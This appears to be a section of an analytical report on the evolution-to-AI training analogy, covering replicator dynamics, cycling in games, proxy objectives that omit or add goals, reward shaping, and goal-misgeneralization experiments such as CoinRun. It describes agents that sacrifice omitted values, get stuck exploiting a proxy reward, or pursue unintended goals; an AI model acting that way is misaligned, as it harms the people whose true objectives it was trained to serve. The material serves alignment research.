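When the types in a population have constant fitnesses, selection raises mean fitness, and there is a precise sense in which it does so by the steepest route. Suppose that three types have fitnesses of 3, 2 and 1 and make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a population. Mean fitness is 1.5. According to the replicator equation, the shares change at these rates:

| Fitness | Share | Rate of change of share | Rate along the ordinary gradient |
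|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The last column shows what would happen if the population followed the ordinary gradient of mean fitness, keeping the total at 100%. The type with a fitness of 2 wouldn't change, because its fitness is halfway between the others', but selection increases it because it is fitter than the current average.

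Selection also follows a gradient, but it uses a different measure of distance between populations, the Fisher metric. This metric divides the square of each change in share by the share itself and adds up the results. A rise from 1% to 2%, which doubles the number of carriers, therefore counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The last column is scaled so that the steps in both columns have the same length by this measure, to two decimal places. Mean fitness rises at a rate of 0.45 under selection and about 0.39 along the ordinary gradient. No other step of the same length raises mean fitness faster than selection does. The rate of 0.45 is also the variance in fitness, as Fisher's theorem implies.

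*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) notes that the replicator equation is called the natural gradient in information geometry, the study of distances between probability distributions. AI researchers use the natural gradient to train models, so the match between selection and training is more than a loose resemblance. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) derives the constant-fitness case directly and confirms that mean fitness increases as the population evolves.

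Selection on new mutations can resemble gradient descent even more closely. In a simple model, a genome consists of two adjustable numbers, like the coordinates of a point on a map, and fitness increases towards the east. A parent has two slightly mutated offspring, and one of them replaces it. If one offspring has moved east and the other west, the eastern one might replace the parent 55% of the time, so the average step is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 of a mutation eastwards. If they have moved north and south, they are equally fit and the average step is zero. Over many generations, the lineage moves up the fitness gradient with some random wandering, much as a model does when each training step uses a small sample of examples.

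This result requires a fixed fitness function, a genome that is a fixed list of continuous numbers, tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and a population of one parent or its two offspring, with no mixing of genes. Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Uneven mutation, for instance, gives a biased version of gradient descent. One critic thinks the equivalence shows little more than that both processes make small, partly random improvements, and points out that a real population can split and move in several directions at once, while gradient descent moves a single model. The derivation is sound for its own model, but that model leaves out frequency-dependent selection, which includes the cases that cause the most trouble for the idea of an objective.

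### Where selection climbs nothing

The bacteria in Kaj Sotala's example can compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Toxin-makers ("rock") beat unprotected bacteria ("scissors"), unprotected bacteria beat those with only the antidote ("paper"), and those with only the antidote beat toxin-makers. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the bacteria have the same baseline fitness, and that each encounter adds 1 to the winner's fitness and subtracts 1 from the loser's.

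Gains and losses then cancel, and mean fitness stays at the baseline whatever the mixture. But the mixture changes. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, analyse this game and show that the population goes round in a cycle under the replicator equation. From a starting point of 60% rock, the cycle looks like this:

| Part of cycle completed | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
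|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1/6 | 44% | 44% | 13% |
| 1/3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| 2/3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 5/6 | 44% | 13% | 44% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

No function of the population's make-up, even one biologists haven't thought of yet, can rise throughout this cycle. It would have to be higher at the end than at the beginning, but the population is the same at both times. In the earlier example with helpers, by contrast, the share of non-helpers always rose.

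According to Harper, the replicator equation does follow a gradient if the fitnesses are the slopes of a single function. In rock-paper-scissors, this would require the effect of more paper on rock's fitness to equal the effect of more rock on paper's, but the effects are −1 and +1. The condition holds for one gene with constant fitnesses, because an organism with alleles A and B has the same fitness whichever allele one is considering.

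The population cycles exactly only if it changes continuously. With separate generations, it spirals outwards, towards mixtures in which one type is nearly absent. Its distance from the equal mixture then increases steadily, but nobody would call this distance the objective of the bacteria's evolution. For selection to have an objective, some quantity would have to always rise and also help explain why the successful variants succeed.

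### Training without a fixed target

The same thing happens in parts of machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images or other data while a second tries to distinguish them from real examples, and each network has its own loss. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) explains that when several losses interact, gradient descent loses its usual guarantee of settling at a local minimum of the loss.

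For example, suppose one program adjusts x to make the product xy smaller, while another adjusts y to make it larger. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 and make very small changes, the point (x, y) circles the origin without settling. With a learning rate of 0.1, it spirals outwards, and its squared distance from the origin grows by 1% per step. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds that models trained against each other on a disguised game of rock-paper-scissors similarly keep returning close to where they started.

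Self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself, can also cycle through the same strategies. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes self-play as mastering a sequence of objectives instead of one set in advance. If a single rating predicts who beats whom, as it roughly does in chess, then learning to beat the latest version raises the program's rating and improves it against everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat rock will play paper, and its successors will play scissors and then rock again. The paper proves that every game of the type it studies is the sum of a part in which ratings predict who wins and a part made of such cycles. In games where players divide limited resources between several contests, which contain many cycles, methods that trained against a whole population of earlier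 players did much better than self-play.

Rock-paper-scissors therefore doesn't separate evolution from all of machine learning, but it does show that whether an objective is explicit is a separate question from whether the process increases it. In self-play, a written rule decides who wins each game and the program uses the result in every update, but training may not increase any fixed function. Selection with constant fitnesses increases mean fitness, although nothing in the process computes it. When Yudkowsky treats fitness as a loss function, he implies that it is both explicit and increased by selection, and in human evolution it may have been neither.

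Even ordinary language model training doesn't use a single loss throughout. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further with examples of good answers and with rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one such sequence for its R1 model in January 2025. The company took a model that could already predict text and trained it to imitate worked solutions. It then rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, trained the model on a broader set of example answers, and finally added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

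Later stages of training often preserve some of the effects of earlier ones. The optimist in "The Standard Analogy" mentions a common penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before training with rewards. Suppose the earlier model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With no penalty, the best policy always gives B. With a standard penalty of moderate strength, the best policy gives B only about 23% of the time, because it depends on the earlier model's probabilities as well as the reward.

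A language model's training has a series of written objectives, so someone who asks what the model was trained for must say which stage they mean. This is still more definite than the situation in biology, because developers can list the loss functions they used and their order.

### Selective breeding as a closer analogy

Some critics of the evolutionary argument say that AI training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and where they live, much as developers decide what data and rewards to use. A breeder's preference is explicit in at least two of the four senses, because the breeder chose it and it directs the selection. If the breeder also records each cow's milk yield, the preference is explicit in the other two senses as well. On this view, dogs are the natural test case, since people bred them to live with humans and they are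 usually friendly to us.

The pessimist in The Standard Analogy replies with cases in which breeding went wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate one another's larvae instead of having fewer young. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that four peaceful hens in a coop each lay five eggs a week. A bully in place of one of them would lay six but reduce each of her three neighbours to four. The coop's total would fall from 20 to 18, but a breeder who picks the best individual layer would pick the bully. The result was bad for egg production, but the birds did have the property the breeder selected for, laying more eggs than their neighbours. The optimist concludes that people can avoid such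 surprises by thinking carefully about the selection they apply. In this case, breeding from the most productive coops would have favoured the peaceful hens.

The optimist also thinks that AI training gives more control than breeding. Breeders can work only with existing variation, and couldn't have bred an animal that speaks perfect English. Natural selection gives even less guidance, since it favours some alleles over others but doesn't specify how an animal should behave in each situation. AI developers can supply a target for every word of a text. These targets greatly limit what a model can do on texts like those in its training, but limit it less in situations that the training didn't cover.

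Breeding is a better analogy than natural selection for how well a chosen criterion shapes a mind, because breeders actually choose a criterion, while biologists have to infer one for natural selection. But the evidence from breeding is mixed, and it comes from animals that remain under human control. Nobody has seen what dogs would do if they were cleverer than their owners. One supporter of the analogy concedes that such dogs might love people and still replace them with owners who suited dogs better, which would repeat the sucralose problem from a different starting point.

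### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's argument compares AI training with the wrong level of human development. Selection acted on genomes, which help build brains with ways of learning and built-in rewards. A person's motives then develop through experience. Selection was thus something like choosing a model's design, learning rule and source of reward, while gradient descent corresponds to the learning a brain does during one person's life.

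Sucralose illustrates the difference. Selection couldn't have favoured an allele for making our ancestors like sucralose, because the substance didn't exist. It favoured a reward for sweetness. A person who now tries a drink containing sucralose finds it rewarding and comes to like it. Something has gone wrong if we compare the person's motives with fitness, but the person has learned to want what was rewarding, which is roughly what we would expect given the rewards that shaped those motives.

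Pope's objection also changes what counts as a new situation. Everyone alive today has a brain that learned from modern experiences, including sweeteners and contraception, whereas the evolutionary argument treats modern people as minds that formed on the ancestral savannah and now act in a different environment. People's present behaviour therefore isn't a direct test of how a finished mind acts when its surroundings change.

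Yudkowsky's side can reply that the built-in rewards, such as the one for sweetness, carried over from the old environment to the new one, where they serve fitness less well. Developers who design a reward and then use it in conditions they didn't foresee could face the same problem. Reward and motive can also differ within a single life. Many people would refuse a machine that stimulated the reward centres of their brains forever, because they care about their friends and work, not only about the reward that helped them form those attachments. Pope's comparison therefore still supports the modest conclusion that training a mind with a signal doesn't guarantee that it will want the signal.

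His objection is more damaging to the stronger forecast. Selection worked through the genome, with only one result to act on for a whole lifetime of learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts the model itself after every batch of examples. So human indifference to fitness is weak evidence about how far a model's goals will depart from its training loss. The evidence would be stronger if developers used an outer training process to produce systems that then did most of their learning on their own, because AI would then also have two levels. Even then, the developers could inspect what the systems had learned and change the rewards before the next round, which nobody could do for human ancestors.

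## What added and omitted mean when the objective is written down

A reward is a number that a program assigns to what a system does, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. When developers train a system on a written reward, the reference objective is known, so this is the easiest case in which to define added and omitted goals. Any difficulty that arises here will also arise for natural selection.

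### Definitions

Suppose that outcomes differ in n features, f₁ to fₙ, such as the number of clean rooms in a house. We can write the reference objective R and the learned goal G as weighted sums of the same features:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

G = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₙfₙ

A feature can then differ between the two in these ways:

- It is an added goal if its weight is zero in R but not in G.
- It is an omitted goal if its weight is zero in G but not in R.
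- It is misweighted if neither weight is zero, but G trades it off against other features at a different rate from R, or gives it the opposite sign.

Only the rates matter for misweighting, because doubling every weight in G wouldn't change which outcome scores higher. Here is an invented example for a household robot:

| Feature | Weight in R | Weight in G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rooms | 2 | 2 | Misweighted against tidy shelves |
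| Tidy shelves | 1 | 4 | Misweighted against clean rooms |
| Unbroken vases | 5 | 0 | Omitted |
| Praise from the owner | 0 | 3 | Added |

This robot would break any number of vases to clean one more room, and would leave a room dirty if that earned it enough praise. Real objectives don't have to be weighted sums, but the definitions still apply if we ask whether an objective depends on a feature at all.

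### The same mismatch under different features

Suppose the reference objective is x + y, where x is the amount of happiness and y the amount of beauty, and the learner values only x. Beauty is an omitted goal. But we could also describe outcomes by their total, s = x + y, together with y. The reference objective is then s, and the learned goal is s − y. Under this description, the learner omits nothing, because it gives the total its full weight, but it has an added aversion to beauty.

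Nothing about the learner has changed. If it can choose between x = 5, y = 1 and x = 3, y = 6, it takes the former, although the latter has the higher total. Both descriptions predict this. Other lists of features give still other results:

| Features | Reference objective | Learned goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x + y | x | y omitted |
| s = x + y, and y | s | s − y | Aversion to y added |
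| s = x + y, and x | s | x | s omitted and x added |
| a = (x + 2y)/3, and b = (x − y)/3 | 2a + b | a + 2b | a and b misweighted |

This holds beyond the example. Any learned goal G equals R + (G − R), so someone who treats G − R as a feature can describe the whole mismatch as an addition. R also equals G + (R − G), so the mismatch can be described as an omission by treating R − G as a feature. The only exceptions are when one objective is a multiple of the other. Which outcomes each objective ranks higher, and how far the learner's choices fall short by the standard of R, stay the same under every description.

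Choosing a list of features raises a problem similar to one in the study of induction. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel developed formal systems of inductive reasoning, and Nelson Goodman objected in 1946 that someone first has to decide which predicates are basic. His best-known example is "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two predicates lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. Neth compares Goodman's problem to choosing a utility function before applying decision theory in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

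Simplicity doesn't settle the choice. The total s looks like a compound of x and y, but someone who starts with s and y will regard x as the compound, since x = s − y. Measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program doesn't fully remove the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a different idealized computer to run the programs can make the probability a simplicity-based rule gives to an objective as large or as small as one likes.

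There are better grounds for preferring one list. People may be able to change some features separately, as when a city demolishes beautiful buildings without making anyone less happy that day. The learner may have separate internal representations of x and y, which researchers could look for. Or the person who wrote the objective may have had separate reasons for valuing each feature. These grounds favour listing x and y if x is happiness and y is beauty. But if x and y are sums of money in two accounts with the same owner, the owner probably cares only about the total, and s is the more natural feature. So there can be factual reasons to prefer one list, but they come from outside the two formulas.

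### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled omission mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so not every combination is possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

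If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy provably ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with high diversity and well-being:

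| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first, so someone who checked the site partway through would conclude that omitting two attributes had done no damage.

How bad the outcome is depends on more than what the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any given level. Neth objects that this guarantees a loss only if some omitted attribute can fall low enough. In his example, the possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero, and the proxy is x. Optimization ends at about x = 4.25, y = 0. If the world started at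 x = 3, y = 3, then x + y falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started at x = 2, y = 2, then x + y rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth adds that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can fail for those too.

Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that any feasible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it identifies what one would have to show about a particular omission. It also explains why the two starting points differ. The condition holds at (3, 3) because every state with y = 0 is worse than that point, and it fails at (2, 2) because some of those states are better.

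In this model, omitting an attribute from the proxy does harm only because the robot can sacrifice that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot had to keep the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy matched true value with those attributes held fixed, every gain in the proxy would be a real gain. They acknowledge that this would be hard to arrange in practice, because people may not have a list of everything to hold constant.

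Including every attribute isn't enough to prevent a bad outcome either. Cross and colleagues consider proxies that include everything people value but trade it off at different rates. In one of their examples, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. They prove that the risk depends on the feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If human value is very low at any of these states, some proxy of this kind will lead there under unlimited optimization. The theorem applies when the set of feasible states is bounded, and it shows that such proxies exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

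They also mention a case in which people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, the formulas in the last row of the earlier table. Suppose a and b can't be negative and can't add up to more than 10. People would choose a = 10, which is worth 20 to them, but the agent chooses b = 10, which is worth only 10 to them. If we describe the same outcomes by x = a + 2b and y = a − b, people value x + y and the agent values only x. The agent's choice lowers y to −10, its minimum, as we'd expect if y were omitted from the agent's objective. The same mismatch can therefore be described as misweighting or omission, depending on which features we use.

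### A reward that treats means as ends

People often pursue one thing for the sake of another. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream and choose vegetables for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she values vegetables for their own sake, it has added a goal. It will then cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

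Their 2026 AAAI conference paper examines how much damage such an addition can do. An agent moves between three states, aiming for the highest possible average reward. In the common state, the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking the agent to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the terminal state, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

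Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always tries to move on spends, on average, 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. Its average reward is (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12. Suppose a proxy reward gives 2 instead of −1 for each step in the instrumental state. Moving on would earn an average proxy reward of (2 + 20)/17, or about 1.29, but staying in the instrumental state earns 2 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

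Marklund and colleagues describe such proxies with the formula

proxy = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, and V, the value of a state, is how much more reward than average the agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. (The proxy may also be rescaled or shifted by a constant.) In this example, V is about 16.8 higher in the instrumental state than in the common state, because a reward of 20 is only one move away. The agent gets stuck once β reaches about 13%. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a smaller β is enough if M is sufficiently large and ε sufficiently small.

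If the features are r and V, V has no weight in the reference objective, so it is an added goal. If the features are the time spent in each of the three states, the instrumental state has a weight of −1 in the reference and 2 in the simpler proxy, so it is misweighted. Calling the mistake an addition better reflects its cause, which is treating a means as an end.

Training can produce this mistake without anyone intending it. A common method infers a reward from people's choices between short sequences of events. It can learn V instead of r if people prefer sequences that end in promising positions but the method assumes they are judging only the rewards within each sequence. Marklund and colleagues prove this for comparisons between single steps, when the choices follow their model and there is enough data.

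They also cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward of this kind. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. However, their theorem about small values of β covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition to be too restrictive for most real cases. The danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat.

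### Additions that do no harm

Programmers often add rewards for progress on purpose, because an agent that is rewarded only at the very end may take a long time to learn anything. This is called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it without changing which ways of acting are better than others. In the three-state example, we can give every state s a number Φ(s) and add the following to the reward whenever the agent goes from s to s′:

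bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 3 for the instrumental state and 0 for the other two. The agent gains 3 when it arrives in the instrumental state, loses 3 when it leaves, and gets no bonus while it stays. Waiting there still earns −1 per step, and a complete trip earns the same total as before. The harmful proxy also added 3 for the instrumental state, but at every step, so waiting there increased the agent's total reward.

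Both rewards contain a term that the reference objective lacks, so both have an added goal by the definition above, but only one changes the best way to act. Whether an addition is harmful therefore depends on the choices it would change.

Small errors can spoil this kind of addition. Adding the change in V at each step to the true reward is a form of shaping, and it preserves the best policy (rule for choosing actions). But Marklund and colleagues report that Bradley Knox and others found that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when the learned reward only approximated the correct combination.

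### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment described earlier, in which an agent rewarded for reaching a coin ran to the end of the level instead. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that headed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that headed for the end of the level.

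Calling the coin an omitted goal and the end of the level an added one assumes that these are the right features. The experiment gives a good reason to use them, because the researchers could move the coin without moving the end of the level.

Counting coins wouldn't establish that the agent's goal omits the coin, since an agent can bump into a coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

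Langosco and colleagues have more direct evidence. Their system has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no significant difference.

The added goal is harder to identify. Each level ends at a wall, so the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. The researchers made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall". The system as a whole has omitted the coin, but its two parts have different added goals.

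Changing the training levels changed the result even though the reward stayed the same, so the reward formula wasn't at fault. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The method tested in *CoinRun* lets an agent keep learning in the new levels without reward information, and that agent went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

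### What the classification needs

Sorting goals into added and omitted, whether for an AI or for human beings as products of evolution, requires a fixed objective that covers the case in question. Even a written reward may not provide one. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether its makers wanted it to find lines or yellow things. The written reward covered only yellow lines, so it doesn't determine which object the agent should have chosen.

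The classification also requires a privileged list of features, chosen for reasons that don't depend on the result someone hopes to get. The list has to suit both the reference objective and the learned goal, which could be difficult if an AI's internal concepts don't match the words its developers use to describe what they want.

Finally, we need a way to tell ends from means. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn reward. When it was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Its behaviour in training, when keys were scarce, could not have shown whether it pursued keys as an end or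 as a means of opening chests.

Even in the test levels, not all key collecting indicates an added goal, because the agent needs some keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same task, notes that a proxy goal is hard to define here and measures the average number of keys the agent carries. At most three chests are within reach in the levels that matter, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably begun to treat keys as a goal in themselves. Researchers have this evidence only because they know how many keys are useful and can create situations where more keys no longer help.

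## Sorting human motives under different candidate objectives

Nobody wrote a reward function for human evolution, so to sort human motives into added and omitted goals, we have to propose a reference objective and check it against the history of life. Many objectives fit that history equally well, and how we sort a given motive depends on which one we choose.

### One history and many objectives

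In *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that selection in a broad sense favours whatever tends to exist. That includes organisms that reproduce, ideas that people remember, tools that are easy to copy and even rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She grants that people have far fewer children than they could, but she thinks genes are only one of the things that selection works on. By this broader standard, she thinks humanity may be doing very well, since it has a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting a very long time, though it also has a large chance of destroying itself first.

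Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that the history of life is what we would expect from a learning algorithm that rewarded genes for the number of their copies in DNA. It is also what we would expect if the algorithm rewarded copies in DNA or in accurate simulations, copies in any format that works as DNA does, or the existence and spread of things in general. He could extend the list forever. These objectives agree about the past but disagree about some possible futures:

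| Candidate objective | People go on reproducing as they do now | Everyone moves into a simulation, genomes included | AI systems with human values replace people and keep no genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in DNA molecules | High | Zero | Zero |
| Copies in any working format | High | High | Zero |
| Persistence of patterns | High | High | High |

Natural selection has no reward formula, whereas researchers could look up the one in CoinRun. According to one reply to Grace, there is no right answer about how to extend the objective to people who replace their DNA with something else.

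The past counts against an objective limited to DNA, though many other candidates remain. Many viruses have genes made of RNA, a related molecule, and selection acts on them too. Many biologists also think that early life used RNA before DNA, in which case the ancestors of human beings have already switched from one molecule to the other.

Grace's own candidate has more serious problems. One critic calls it group selection under another name. Selection favours variants that increase their share of a population, even if they drive the whole population to extinction, and the Price equation has no term for total existence. The earlier example of the disappearing helpers illustrates this. Grace could answer that we now see only what persisted, because populations that died out are gone. That is true and explains which lineages are left, but it doesn't explain how the minds in them came to be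 as they are. Jacob Cannell's critic in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* similarly distinguishes the general process by which self-copying patterns come to dominate from the line of ancestors that led to one species, and argues that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the human line.

Long survival would also be weak evidence about human motives, because staying alive and gathering resources help with almost any ambitious goal. Even creatures that cared only about painting would have reason to avoid extinction and spread to other planets. Persistence in the broadest sense also excludes almost nothing, because if the universe ends in a cold, uniform state that lasts practically forever, every process leads to something very persistent.

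Byrnes suggests asking which candidate most resembles the situation of programmers building a powerful AI, rather than which captures the true essence of natural selection. This is sensible for forecasting what AI will do, but it makes the reference objective depend on the forecaster's purpose. Byrnes thinks that none of the candidates is close enough to teach much, and that human evolution proves only that reinforcement learning can produce a system whose goals don't match its reward.

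### Six motives under five objectives

The verdicts in the next table are original to this report. They use a lenient test, under which a motive fits an objective if acting on it normally increases what the objective counts, and is an addition if it doesn't. Hardly anyone has the motive in the last row, so the question there is whether its absence means human goals omit something.

"Gene copies now" is the number of copies of a person's genes that reach the next generation under present conditions. "Lineage persistence" means having descendants in the distant future. "Any pattern" is Grace's candidate, and "selected traits" is Kaj Sotala's view that selection favoured various particular traits.

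| Motive | Gene copies now | Inclusive fitness in ancestral conditions | Lineage persistence | Any pattern | Selected traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking sweetness | Added: energy is plentiful and too much sugar does harm | Fits: it led to scarce energy | Added: it does little for distant descendants | Fits: it keeps sugar cane and recipes in existence | Fits: selection favoured the taste |
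| Sexual desire, with contraception | Added: no conception, no copies | Fits: the same desire led to births | Unclear: a small family may be richer, or may die out | Unclear: it depends what people do instead | Fits: selection favoured the desire |
| Love of one's children | Fits: they carry the parent's genes | Fits: they needed years of care | Fits: the line continues through them | Fits: they also learn languages and customs | Fits: selection favoured the love |
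| Adopting unrelated children | Added: relatedness is about zero | Depends: the act didn't help kin, but tenderness towards nearby children often did | Added: they continue someone else's line | Fits: they learn the family's way of life | Fits: Sotala includes care for other people's children |
| Art and curiosity | Mostly added: they take time from raising children | Curiosity fits, as it helped people find food; art is disputed | Curiosity fits if it leads to medicine; art is unclear | Fits: works and ideas can last | Fits for Sotala; others call art a by-product |
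| Wanting as many gene copies as possible | Omitted: acting on it would produce more | Probably no omission: calculating fitness would have caused mistakes | Unclear: the most copies soon may not last longest | No omission: genes are one pattern among many | No omission: selection never favoured this desire |

Love of one's children is the only motive classified the same way under every objective in the table. Contraception, art and the taste for sweetness change category depending on the objective. So does adoption, which is an addition if we count gene copies but not if we count lasting patterns.

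The first two objectives are almost the same quantity at different dates, yet the taste for sweetness and sexual desire are sorted differently under each. In the argument about AI, ancestral conditions explain why people have these motives, while present conditions are the standard for judging them. This is a fair way to show that surroundings matter, but no change in the motives themselves moved them from one category to the other.

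### Adaptations in new surroundings

In his essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that organisms carry out adaptations rather than try to maximize fitness. The title comes from the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who recommend thinking of organisms this way. For example, taste buds that once led people to scarce sugar and fat now lead them to ice cream.

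Yudkowsky distinguishes four things that people confuse when they talk about what a taste bud is for. Its cause is a long history of ancestors who liked sugar, ate apples and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's learning circuits. One consequence, for a modern person, may be overeating and having fewer children. Its meaning depends on how a person regards eating chocolate. A screwdriver has the same four aspects. It exists because of a designer's idea, but that idea is not present in its atoms, and a murderer can use the screwdriver as a weapon.

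On this account, liking ice cream was never about genes, so a person who likes it isn't miscalculating how to spread them. The fitness of past sugar-eaters is part of what caused the taste. Calling the taste "added" compares that cause with the taste's present consequences.

A comparison with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, supports Yudkowsky's view that organisms are adaptation-executers. One reader raised it as an objection, arguing that this view is like saying Deep Blue executed instructions and didn't maximize its expected position. Deep Blue did both, because its instructions included a way of scoring positions and it chose moves by looking ahead to the scores. Human brains also look ahead, but to food, company or a pleasant evening, and they contain no score for inclusive fitness.

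### When the objective is a single number

The table depends on the lenient test, which is looser than the definition of an added goal. If the objective is the number of gene copies, it contains no other goal. Under that definition, liking sweetness, sexual desire and love of one's children are then all added goals, and the number of gene copies is the only goal omitted.

Suppose one woman loves children and raises six, while another loves music and raises none. Under the strict sorting, both have added goals and omitted gene copies. The same is true of a dragonfly that has mated at every opportunity, since its brain can't represent genes. The sorting groups all three together even though their reproductive success is very different, and we learn only what we already knew, that none of them has the number of gene copies in mind.

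We could instead measure how much each motive contributes to the number of gene copies. Cannell does this for the human species as a whole by comparing it with other great apes. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he takes evolution's utility function to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he adds that human brains have been steering the world towards their own goals for about 10,000 years, so he treats humanity's high score on this measure as evidence about those goals.

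How well a person scores on reproduction depends on what we compare them with. A man with two children has done twice as well as an ape with one, but if he could have had 200 through sperm donation, he has achieved 1% of what was possible. Cannell prefers the first kind of comparison and his critic prefers the second. The man's motives are the same in both, and we can't tell from the score which of his goals produced it.

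Cannell's critic also offers direct evidence about motives. The critic feels revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of one person, even if that person were the critic, and hopes that people will eventually end the competition to increase DNA copies. Someone with these attitudes places negative value on additional gene copies beyond some point. This clearly conflicts with gene copying as an objective, whether or not hunger and love count as additions.

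### Dividing fitness into parts

An obvious fix is to divide the number into parts that resemble human motives, such as survival, mating and parental care. Hunger and fear would then serve survival, sexual desire would serve mating, and love of children would serve parental care. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* proposed a similar list.

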